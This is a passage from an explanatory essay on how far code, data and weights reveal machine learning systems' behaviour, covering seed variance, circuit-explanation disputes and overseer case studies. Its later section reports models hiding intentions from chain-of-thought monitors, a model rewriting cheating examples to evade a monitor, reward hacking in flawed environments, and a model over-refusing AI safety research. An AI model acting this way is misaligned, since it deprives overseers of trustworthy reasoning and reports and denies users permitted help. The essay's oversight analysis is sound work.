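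Some variation between runs is noise in the test, because two equally good models will get slightly different scores on a few hundred questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, which would fall to about 0.21 with an unlimited supply of questions. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. A spread of a point or so on a small test is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, but test noise cannot explain a range from 0 to 66 percent.

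### Stable loss, different answers

The BERT experiments repeated only the last stage of training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 complete pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the starting weights and how the script shuffled the text and packed it into batches.

Models of the same size reached similar accuracy and improved at about the same points in training. Only two of the 50 runs went clearly wrong, with sudden jumps in the loss and a drop in accuracy. Both were among the ten runs of the largest model, so bigger models may fail more often than 2 in 50.

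The models agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. It settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, chance gives 25 percent agreement, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models pick the same answer about 62 percent of the time. Someone who knew the code, the data and the score of one run could predict another run's score quite well, but would often be wrong about its answer to a particular question.

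The team also tried to predict how well a run would turn out from statistics of its weights during training. Even with this information, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to make reliable predictions.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used some of the same models to compare the probabilities that different runs gave to each possible next token. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, the runs' predictions became less similar even as the loss kept falling. After that, the predictions of the larger models slowly became more similar again, while runs of the smallest models ended up about as different from each other as they had been before training.

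Frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" and "of" were much the same in every run, while rare words, nouns and verbs varied more. Readers of the code and data can therefore be fairly confident that a model will learn ordinary grammar, but less confident about what it will say on an unusual subject.

Loss varies little between repeated training runs of the same model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 across runs of a model with 300 million weights. A difference of that size changes the typical probability of the right next token by less than one percent of its value. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, produced nearly as much variation as changing both. Removing one source of randomness would therefore do little to reduce the variation.

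Work on larger models gives a similar mixture of stable and unstable results. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) both report repeated pretraining. The second tests whether starting training on artificial data improves a model. Two other papers repeated only the fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) covers human-like errors of judgement in language models, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) covers models trained to reason in Greek.

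| Study | Runs | More stable | Less stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physics of Language Models* | 1.3 billion weights, eight seeds | Prediction of Wikipedia text, and a test of choosing sensible endings | Accuracy on other benchmarks |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* | 3 billion weights, three seeds per method | Whether the method helped or hurt on each type of practical task | Effect on a grammar test, from −0.3 to +0.9 points |
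| *Planted in Pretraining* | Fine-tuning, three seeds | Score on a general knowledge test | Strength of some biases, from near zero to much higher |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Fine-tuning of a model with 35 billion weights, three seeds | Reasoning always in Greek, 132 to 152 words long | Share of replies without the requested answer line, from 3 to 41 percent |

The Greek model reasoned in Greek in every run, as its developers intended, but the seed had a large effect on whether it finished with an answer in the right format. A reader could therefore expect the Greek reasoning but not the correctly formatted answer. Differences between seeds were also larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested. Anyone who compares two versions of training code by running each one once may therefore mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of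 the code.

Averages are more predictable than single runs. *Planted in Pretraining* found that averaging bias scores over three seeds recovered much of the fully fine-tuned model's pattern. The code and data may therefore determine a general tendency even when they don't determine how strongly any one model shows it.

This supports a limited form of Buswell's claim. A reader can reasonably forecast a model's loss, its average score on many tests and its grasp of common grammar. But people know these things are stable from training many models, not from deducing it from the code, as one can deduce the results 1 and −1 from the formula for w. Forecasts for new kinds of model, or for models much larger than these studies covered, depend on the pattern continuing. Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that larger models will agree more, but D'Amour and colleagues found large differences on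 damaged images even in a bigger classifier trained on far more data.

### How people read machine learning code

The seed studies set a limit on what even a perfect reader could learn, and a few experiments have tested how real readers do. Weber, Winiker and Mayer (2024), in *An Investigation of How Software Developers Read Machine Learning Code*, began by collecting 3,515 public Python projects, of which 1,534 used machine learning. They counted grammatical constructs in the projects they could process, and 79 of 86 constructs differed in frequency between the two groups. Machine learning projects had relatively more import statements, which load other people's code, and less code for handling errors. With so many projects, even small differences become statistically significant, so the count of 79 does not measure how much the two kinds of code differ.

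The team then tracked the eye movements of 18 developers, 12 with machine learning experience and 6 without. Each developer read eight pieces of Python, half of which used machine learning, and summarised what each piece did. They read ordinary code from top to bottom in 46 of 72 cases, but machine learning code in only 28. More often they jumped around in it and went back to earlier lines. Weber and Winiker, in *A Closer Look at Machine Learning Code*, had also found that developers attend to different parts of the two kinds of code.

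Experienced developers spent much of their time on function calls, and seven of the twelve said that the names of particular models helped them, especially in import statements. Less experienced developers looked for clear variable names and familiar steps such as drawing a chart. The experienced group seems to have recognised a named method and filled in the rest from memory. This is closer to textual reading than to tracing, since the name stands for a procedure whose steps are not shown. Recognising the name works well for identifying the kind of model, but the name stays the same whatever the model has learned.

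The experiment has limits. The longest piece of code had 60 lines, and the researchers chose pairs with similar structure, which may have hidden some of the differences they had found in the larger collection. They also removed comments because these might have drawn too much attention. That makes sense in a study of eye movements, but textual readers rely on comments, and nearly all the less experienced developers said comments help them. The main results concern where people looked, not how well they understood the code.

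Ntentos, Warnett and Zdun's *On the understandability of machine learning practices* (2025) measured how correctly 158 participants answered questions about the design of machine learning systems. The questions covered practices such as saving checkpoints or reusing a model trained for another task. One group had only the source code, and the other also had diagrams of the system.

| Type of system | Correct, code only | Correct, code and diagrams | Average time, code only | Average time, code and diagrams |
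|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 71 percent | 78 percent | 26 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 68 percent | 66 percent | 31 minutes | 32 minutes |

Diagrams improved the answers about deep learning but not those about reinforcement learning, and the differences in time were not significant. The 71 percent is encouraging because it means that people who have only the code can find out a good deal about how developers built a system. It gives little indication of whether they could predict what the system does after training.

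Better organisation may also help. In *Investigating the Impact of SOLID Design Principles on Machine Learning Code Understanding*, Cabral, Villamizar and colleagues (2024) rearranged code from a working system that warns oil refineries when they are likely to give off strong smells. They followed five common design rules, one of which is that each part of a program should do only one job. The 48 data scientists who read the new version found the code easier to understand than the 52 who read the original. But the participants rated the difficulty themselves on a scale from 1 to 5, and people can feel they understand a program better without being able to say more about what it does.

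None of these three teams asked readers to predict the behaviour of a trained system. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models would suit such an experiment, because the weights are public. Researchers could show people the training code and data and ask which kinds of sentence the models would get wrong. Careful readers might well foresee the failures on passive sentences, which nearly every model got wrong. For the swapped sentences, they could at best predict a range of accuracies, since the same code and data produced models that were always wrong and models that were right two thirds of the time.

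## Whether a trained network contains one program

McCoy and colleagues' 100 language models came from the same code and gave different answers. Networks can also give the same answers by different means. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd. All 30 are always right, but the smallest group of units that carries the running answer has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

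Anyone who holds that a trained network's weights are a program has to explain what would make an account of that program correct, and whether several accounts could be correct at once.

### What it takes to carry out a procedure

The usual standard is causal abstraction. A researcher first writes the proposed procedure as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier ones. The researcher then supplies a mapping that translates the network's internal states into values of those variables. The network carries out the procedure if changing the state that stands for a variable has the same effect, after translation, as changing the variable itself:

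translation of (network run with the change) = procedure run with the translated change

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe many existing methods of reverse engineering in these terms, including circuit analysis.

Take the function (a AND b) OR c, where each input is 0 or 1. One procedure computes m = a AND b, then m OR c. Another computes p = a OR c and q = b OR c, then p AND q. The two agree on all eight inputs, so testing outputs alone cannot separate them. Each of these small networks follows one of the procedures:

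| Network | Hidden layer | Output is 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| AND-first | m is 1 if a + b > 1.5, and c passes through unchanged | m + c > 0.5 |
| OR-first | p is 1 if a + c > 0.5, and q is 1 if b + c > 0.5 | p + q > 1.5 |

To look for m, a researcher runs a network on one input, replaces whatever stands for m with its value from a second input, and lets the run finish. Suppose the first input is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 1, 1). The swap changes m from 1 to 0 while c stays at 0, so under the AND-first procedure the output should drop from 1 to 0. It does in the AND-first network. In the OR-first network, p and q are both 1 on both inputs, so a swap changes nothing and the output stays at 1. No mapping can show that this network computes a AND b as an intermediate step, because its hidden layer has the same values for both inputs.

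Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and they score a proposed procedure by how often the network's output matches the prediction.

In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own neuron. Suppose one neuron held m + c and another held m − c. Neither value is m, but half their sum is, and a researcher can change m without changing c by adding the same amount to both. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a real network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, "same" or "different". Psychologists had proposed that people check each pair and then compare the results. No grouping of the network's neurons matched that procedure, but a match appeared after a rotation, which mixes the neurons' values much as the sum and difference mix m and c.

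The verdict therefore depends on which mappings a researcher allows. Much of the dispute about uniqueness comes down to that choice.

### The clock and the pizza

The best-understood trained network in the literature does modular addition by adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the clock procedure and found that similar networks seemed to use a different one. The clock procedure requires multiplying coordinates, which attention can do. When they made attention weight all inputs equally, the networks appeared to average the points representing the two numbers instead.

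For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour dial, the points are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). Their midpoint, (−0.43, −0.25), lies inside the circle at 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2. Nearly every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint at either 30 or 210 degrees, on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza".

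The exceptions are pairs that face each other across the dial. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the answers are 2 and 4. In general the pizza's score for a candidate answer is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are:

pizza score = |cos(half the angle between the inputs)| × clock score

The factor is 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for 10 and 4. When several dials turn at different speeds, a pair that is weak on one dial can be stronger on another. Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers. Their fixed-attention network got 33 percent of sums right when they kept only one dial, and 91 percent with three. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three dials.

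They also compared the formulas with the outputs of the fixed-attention network, one dial at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation and the clock formula about 75 percent. The gap matters more than either figure because the formulas overlap. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each one explains 81 percent of the variation in artificial data made from the other.

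"The Clock and the Pizza" reports a sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the proportions of fixed and ordinary attention varied, with some apparent hybrids near the boundary. Only 34 percent of the paper's one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more tangled curves, which the paper leaves for later study.

Two later papers from an overlapping group of researchers argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one thing. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a whole number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10, although either remainder alone would leave many candidates. On their account, each dial gives an approximate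 version of such a remainder, favouring a band of nearby answers, and the network adds these together. The clock and the pizza would then be like two programs that both search a road network outwards from a starting point but store their lists of places differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock occurs in practice. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and one of their pizza networks and examined the values entering the neurons of the first layer after attention. In both, the neurons for a single dial traced the same filled disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave a similar result. The supporting theorem shows that the clock cannot arise if each neuron adds one wave for the first number to one wave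 of the same frequency for the second, and if training treats the two numbers alike. The team checked these assumptions only for addition on a dial.

The two groups measured different parts of the network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at the middle, where the two kinds of network are nearly identical, though still statistically distinguishable. Zhong and colleagues also looked at the output, where the right answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in one kind of network and much less in the other. Both findings can be true, in which case whether the networks run the same procedure depends on how much detail the description includes.

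The dispute also affects Nanda, Chan and colleagues' original account. The circles, the handful of frequencies and the formula for the final scores are not in doubt. But the later work, if it is right about networks like theirs, casts doubt on the middle step, where the network was supposed to multiply coordinates to get the angle of the sum. Researchers were still revising the account more than two years later, although it was the field's clearest success and the task had fewer than 13,000 possible inputs.

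### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers in the clock dispute compare different networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* how many explanations fit a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR ("one or the other but not both") and listed every possible explanation.

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' values. They found 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures and searching for places in the network where either one passed every interchange test. Both procedures passed,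 in a total of 159 places.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for labelled circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for procedures matched to places. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the count, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the decrease was no longer statistically clear after four functions.

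These numbers are somewhat inflated. Méloux and colleagues count the same procedure in two places as two incompatible explanations, and they count a circuit with one harmless extra connection as a new circuit. They also considered only explanations made of logic gates, and running a circuit by itself is a weaker test than it looks.

An example shows why. Suppose one network contains both the AND-first and the OR-first networks, with a final unit that outputs 1 if either half does. If either half is deleted, the other still gives the right answer for all eight inputs, so a search for circuits would find two perfect ones that follow different procedures. But if a researcher swaps m in the intact network, as in the earlier test, the OR-first half keeps the output at 1 and the prediction fails. Neither procedure alone describes the whole network, which computes the answer twice, once by each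 procedure. Méloux and colleagues suggest a remedy along these lines, which is to require researchers to justify whatever their explanation leaves out.

That would not remove all the ambiguity, since their 159 matches came from interchange tests. The ambiguity also extends beyond toy networks, although the evidence from language models is newer and more mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs of it in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language model. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the competing circuits could not be substituted for one another, so they were more than different descriptions of one mechanism.

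*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that a model can have several circuits that overlap little but each closely reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible sets of connections grows so fast with network size that some very different sets must add up to almost the same total. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, a small difference in the total does not change it. Because the proof allows this small error, it applies to nearly faithful circuits, which are the only kind researchers find in practice.

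### When any network matches any procedure

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping may be any reversible function of a layer's values, however complicated, then every network that solves a task passes the interchange tests for every procedure that solves that task.

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
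- Different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some state of each layer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the procedure's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The OR-first network is an exception because it doesn't give every input a different internal state. It gives (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) the same one, so no mapping could recover a AND b from it. Large language models rarely give two inputs the same internal state. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost never do, if rounding is ignored.

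A sufficiently complicated mapping can determine from the internal state which input the network received, and so compute any variable in the procedure. After a swap, it can select a state that makes the remaining layers produce the predicted output. The mapping then does the computation, and the network only has to retain the input and produce the output.

Such mappings can be proved to exist, and the team showed that they can also be learned. They used sentences of the form "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Anna". The procedure had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. When the mapping was a neural network, language models with random weights scored 100 percent on the interchange tests, although they had learned nothing and could not do the task. On the same-or-different task, networks with random weights scored over 80 percent.

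Mappings restricted to rotations and similar transformations gave more plausible results. On the sentences about names, their scores rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But the scores were sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a simple mapping can contribute some of the answer.

### The cost of finding circuits

Even with an agreed standard, finding the best explanation may take too long. GPT-2's smallest version has 144 attention heads, and a circuit may include or omit each one, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations without counting single neurons. *Same behavior, different mechanism* could test every combination for only the 14 most influential heads, a total of 16,384 subsets.

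Clever search might avoid trying every combination, but it has limits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result by Adolfi and colleagues that finding minimal circuits is intractable, and so doesn't require its circuits to be minimal. Without that requirement, finding a circuit is trivial because the whole network is one, but there are also very many others. In practice, researchers use shortcuts that score components one by one, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that just paraphrasing the prompts can change the results markedly.

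This kind of intractability is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that every network is hard. Ordinary software has a worse version of the problem, because no method can find the shortest equivalent for every program. People still read programs without knowing whether they are the shortest.

### Choosing between accounts

One response is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones such as rotations. The theorem then no longer applies, and trained and random models give different results. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and some small networks don't. Geiger and colleagues point to recurrent networks that store a repeated symbol's position in the size of a signal and its identity in the direction, so that no linear mapping separates them. They know of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working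 assumption for language models, but a researcher who relies on it may miss information that is stored nonlinearly.

Preferring the simplest explanation helps less. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise good account. A network also need not be simple. The doubled network above contains two procedures, so the shorter account of it would be wrong.

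A better test is whether an account predicts what the network will do on inputs that were not used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible mappings on sentences with new names, the scores collapsed. Geiger and colleagues centre their reply on this kind of prediction. They accept that a network may, in a thin sense, carry out every procedure the theorem allows, but they say that most such matches explain nothing, because people want explanations so that they can predict behaviour they have not yet seen. They cite work in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would cope with changed versions of a task, such as judging whether a price in an unfamiliar currency falls within a range.

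They overstate one point in their favour when they write that Sutter's team could not learn the complicated mappings. This was true of only one of the three procedures tried on the same-or-different task. The mappings were otherwise learnable, and they held up on new examples of the same kind. A test on new inputs is therefore informative only if the inputs differ in a way that matters, and a researcher has to guess in advance which differences might matter.

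The remaining option is to accept several true descriptions. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different quantities and make identical predictions. Software is a closer comparison, since the same program can be correctly described as a sorting routine and as a sequence of machine instructions. Accepting both descriptions makes sense for the clock and the pizza if they are two ways of carrying out one more general method. But it doesn't work for the AND-first and OR-first accounts of a single network, because they predict different results when someone changes the network's insides, so one experiment can refute one of them.

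### Consequences for the claim that networks cannot be read

None of this supports the meaning claim, that the weights contain no steps corresponding to anything people have concepts for. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of translations, although Fazi had warned that there might be nothing to translate. The theorem does weaken some of the evidence against the meaning claim. If researchers can use a flexible mapping to find a procedure in random weights, finding one that way in a trained model is no evidence that the model uses it. Better evidence comes from cases like the OpenAI team's bracket circuit, where the team read a procedure from the weights and used it to correctly predict one of the model's mistakes.

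The scale claim gains some support, since nobody can find a large network's smallest circuit by trying every possible one. The omission claim is unchanged, with one qualification in favour of reading source code. The file that defines the network shows whether attention is fixed or learned, and in Zhong and colleagues' experiments that choice largely determined which pattern of outputs appeared.

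These results count against the phrase "the program", which Karpathy's comparison with a compiled binary might suggest. Because a trained network has no original source code to check against, a reader can be wrong about it only by making predictions that fail.

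## What each kind of reading has shown overseers

An overseer is anyone responsible for checking a system, such as a developer's safety staff, an outside auditor or a regulator. Overseers rarely begin with a complete set of code, data and weights. More often, someone notices a fault or some files become public, and the overseer has to decide what to read. Recent cases involve training code, the software that runs finished models, a social network's ranking code and the program around a coding assistant. The answer did not come from reverse engineering the weights in any of these cases.

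### Reward code that saw the model's reasoning

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to misbehave without revealing it there.

Such penalties can arise in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program called the reward code scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A small mistake in the reward code can apply a penalty to the wrong text. The simplified example below is meant to penalize shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good grade without doing the task, such as altering a test so that it passes. The first line is what the programmer meant to write, and the second contains the error.

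`score = grade(answer) - penalty(answer)`

`score = grade(answer) - penalty(reasoning + answer)`

Suppose passing a task earns 1 point, the penalty for a shortcut is 0.8, and the penalty program detects a shortcut only when the model writes about it.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly and passes 40 percent of the time | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.2 |
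| Takes a shortcut and keeps quiet | 1 |

A reader who traces the faulty line can see that a model gets the most reward by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. But overseers have to compare what a particular model did with what it wrote to learn how often it discovers this, and whether it gives up some shortcuts altogether. An overseer who read only the reasoning could wrongly conclude that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

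*CoT Monitoring* describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which heavily penalizing models' reasoning led the models to hide their intentions. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a safety report in which Google states a policy of avoiding training directly against its monitors. According to Zvi's summary of the report, Argon, the Google model it covers, produces readable reasoning by default but can often evade a monitor when it has a motive, though doing so somewhat reduces its performance on hard tasks. Readable reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but overseers can't treat it as a full record of what the model computed.

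In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed an error that gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic could locate the error but was uncertain how much it had changed the final model. The company thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets.

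In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers replaced the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase, and the model still solved mathematics problems as well as before. If the model had been hiding information in its exact choice of words, the paraphrase should have destroyed that information. The test can't show whether the model leaves things out of its written reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have found the error sooner. It proposes the simple check of taking 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received and looking for reasoning in them. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 samples are clean is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). But this check works only for common faults. An earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01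 percent of samples, and 100 random samples would miss a fault that rare about 99 times in 100. The affected samples came near the end of training, so Redwood Research suggests looking harder at especially influential stages.

Its other proposal is to change only the reasoning in an episode and see whether the score changes. This is Arakawa's verificational reading applied to a training setup. It can run automatically on many episodes, and nobody has to understand each team's reward code first. Redwood Research estimates that it should have taken a few hours of work to notice the 8 percent error and a couple of weeks to build a process to catch such errors. These are an outsider's guesses, and the post says that it is speculating about what happened inside the company.

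A person doing the check also has to know that the reward code isn't supposed to see the reasoning. Reasoning from an older model, Claude Opus 4, had also reached the oversight signal, and Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities about whether Anthropic wanted to avoid it. The same line of code can therefore be a bug in one project and deliberate in another. Tracing shows what the reward code sees, but finding out whether anyone intended it requires textual reading, and the answer is more likely to be in plans and messages than in the code.

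### From a flawed exercise to a model's behaviour

Anthropic also reads tasks before training on them. Each task comes with an environment, which is a small simulated workplace with its own instructions and scoring code. Reviewers look for ways a model could score well by cheating. Anthropic found and fixed numerous flawed environments this way before training Mythos Preview, but it missed some and trained on them. It has not measured how effective the review is.

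A second check is an automatic monitor that reads the model's training episodes. Anthropic tested it on realistic examples of cheating. For about 90 percent of the types tested, the monitor caught the cheating often enough to rate it as a severe problem. The types it missed included a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grading program accepted it. The monitor also had trouble with models that completed only the part of a task that would be graded, perhaps because each step of such work can look ordinary.

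Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught to make them harder to detect. None fell below the threshold for a severe problem when the model had a single attempt, but about 40 percent did when it could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. That argument depends on the reward code not using the monitor, which is another reason to check what the reward code receives.

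Even visible cheating during training is a poor guide to a model's later behaviour. Anthropic noticed some instances of cheating while training Mythos Preview that loosely resembled the worrying behaviour the model later showed inside the company. But it wrote that "it was not clear how these would generalize to real use", and it had not understood the level of risk when it first gave the model to its own staff.

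An experiment from August 2026 shows why such forecasts are difficult. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model began cheating readily on graded tasks. On tests unrelated to cheating or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it in a prompt that it would be graded, and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do what it had refused.

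In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues had trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became malicious even on topics unrelated to programming. In both experiments, people knew exactly what was wrong with the training material. Someone who read it beforehand could reasonably have expected bad behaviour to spread equally widely in both, and would have been wrong about at least one.

Reading training data can still help identify the cause of a model's behavior if an experiment follows. Anthropic found that one of its models was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing sets of training examples, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. The investigators formed this hypothesis by reading the data, then tested it and found that those features did change how often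 the model refused. They corrected the imbalance without adding any training data about safety research.

### Faults in the software that runs a model

In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three separate faults in the software that serves the models, which passes requests to the hardware and chooses each word of the reply. Some users had instead suspected that the company was deliberately saving money.

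The first fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Then a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem much worse, and at its peak 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour went to the wrong servers. The second fault was a wrong setting on some servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to an English question could contain a few Thai or Chinese characters, and generated code could contain an obvious syntax error.

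The third fault was in the step that selects the most probable tokens. The models used a 16-bit number format that can store 2.484375 and 2.5 but nothing in between, so scores of 2.490 and 2.486 both become 2.484375. If one part of the program compares the rounded scores while another compares more precise ones, they can disagree about which token is best, and the best token may drop out of the selection. Anthropic had added a workaround for a problem of this kind in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the selection code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

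In this case, procedural reading explained a change in a language model's behaviour without anyone interpreting a weight. An overseer who assumed that bad answers must come from the trained network would have looked in the wrong place. The explanation is also more complete than any from the training cases, because engineers could trace a request from the server that received it to the output token, and then correct the step that failed.

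Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes Anthropic's notice that one bug had affected Sonnet 4 from 5 August, with a growing impact from 29 August. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, the company announced that it had identified the root causes, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports the company's admission that the problems went unnoticed internally for too long.

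The faults were hard to trace, partly because they overlapped, so different users saw different symptoms at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also points to the difficulty of running the service on three hardware platforms. The selection fault came and went depending on how many requests the computer processed together and whether debugging tools were on. Part of that fault was in the compiler, so a reader of the source would have seen a correct request for the most probable tokens. Someone had to run the program to discover that it did something else, as with the crash that Lane and colleagues found in ELIZA.

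People outside the company could do none of this. They could compare answers from day to day, and their complaints prompted the investigation. But they had no access to the serving code, so they had to take Anthropic's word about the three faults and its statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The detail of the account makes it credible, since former employees could easily contradict a false story with this many technical particulars, but it doesn't replace an outside check.

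### X's ranking code in 2023 and 2026

Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. The system first gathered candidate posts for each user. A neural network with about 48 million weights then estimated the probability of each of ten reactions to a post, such as a like or a reply. A hand-written formula multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added up the results. Twitter withheld the trained weights but listed the multipliers in notes published with the code.

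| Reaction | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 |
| "Show less often", block or mute | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

Suppose the network predicts a 10 percent chance that a user will like a post and a 1 percent chance that they will reply. The post scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5, or 0.185. If the network also predicts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a report, the score falls by 0.369 to −0.184. An overseer can see from this that a small predicted risk of a report was enough to outweigh the predicted likes and replies.

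The table's multiplier for a reply is 27 times its multiplier for a like, and many readers concluded that one reply was "worth" 27 likes. But that ratio alone doesn't measure how much Twitter valued conversation. According to the notes, Twitter originally set the multipliers so that each kind of reaction would contribute about equally to the average score, and replies needed a larger one because they are much rarer than likes. The company had since adjusted the numbers, so they did reflect some preferences.

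Readers also found labels that recorded whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a Democrat, a Republican or a "power user". In the published code, these labels fed statistics that the company used to compare groups and did not enter the ranking score, though their names, read as text, suggested favouritism. Twitter soon deleted them. The labels showed whose reach the company's engineers had thought worth tracking, but they were not evidence that the code promoted those people. A separate rule did openly favour paying subscribers by multiplying their posts' scores.

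In January 2026 X published a replacement built around a transformer adapted from the Grok language model. According to its notes, X had removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the hand-written rules. The model predicts how a user will react to each new post based on their past likes, replies and other actions. A formula still multiplies each prediction by a set number and adds up the results, but this time X did not publish those numbers.

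Some hand-written rules survived, and people could read them much as before. Filters remove duplicates, posts from blocked accounts and posts that are too old. Another rule lowers the score of further posts by an author who already has one near the top. The code that defines the network lets each candidate post draw on the user's history but not on the other candidates. A reader can therefore tell from the source alone that, whatever the weights are, the network's predictions for a post don't depend on which other posts it is ranking.

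Readers lost information for two reasons. They no longer knew how much a report counted relative to a like, because X withheld a short list of multipliers that it could publish at any time. They could also no longer inspect the written signals, because training had replaced them, and publishing the multipliers would not bring them back. If the model had learned that angry political posts keep certain users reading, no line of the source would mention anger or politics. An overseer who suspected this would need the weights or the ability to run the model on chosen histories, or would have to set up test accounts and record what they were shown.

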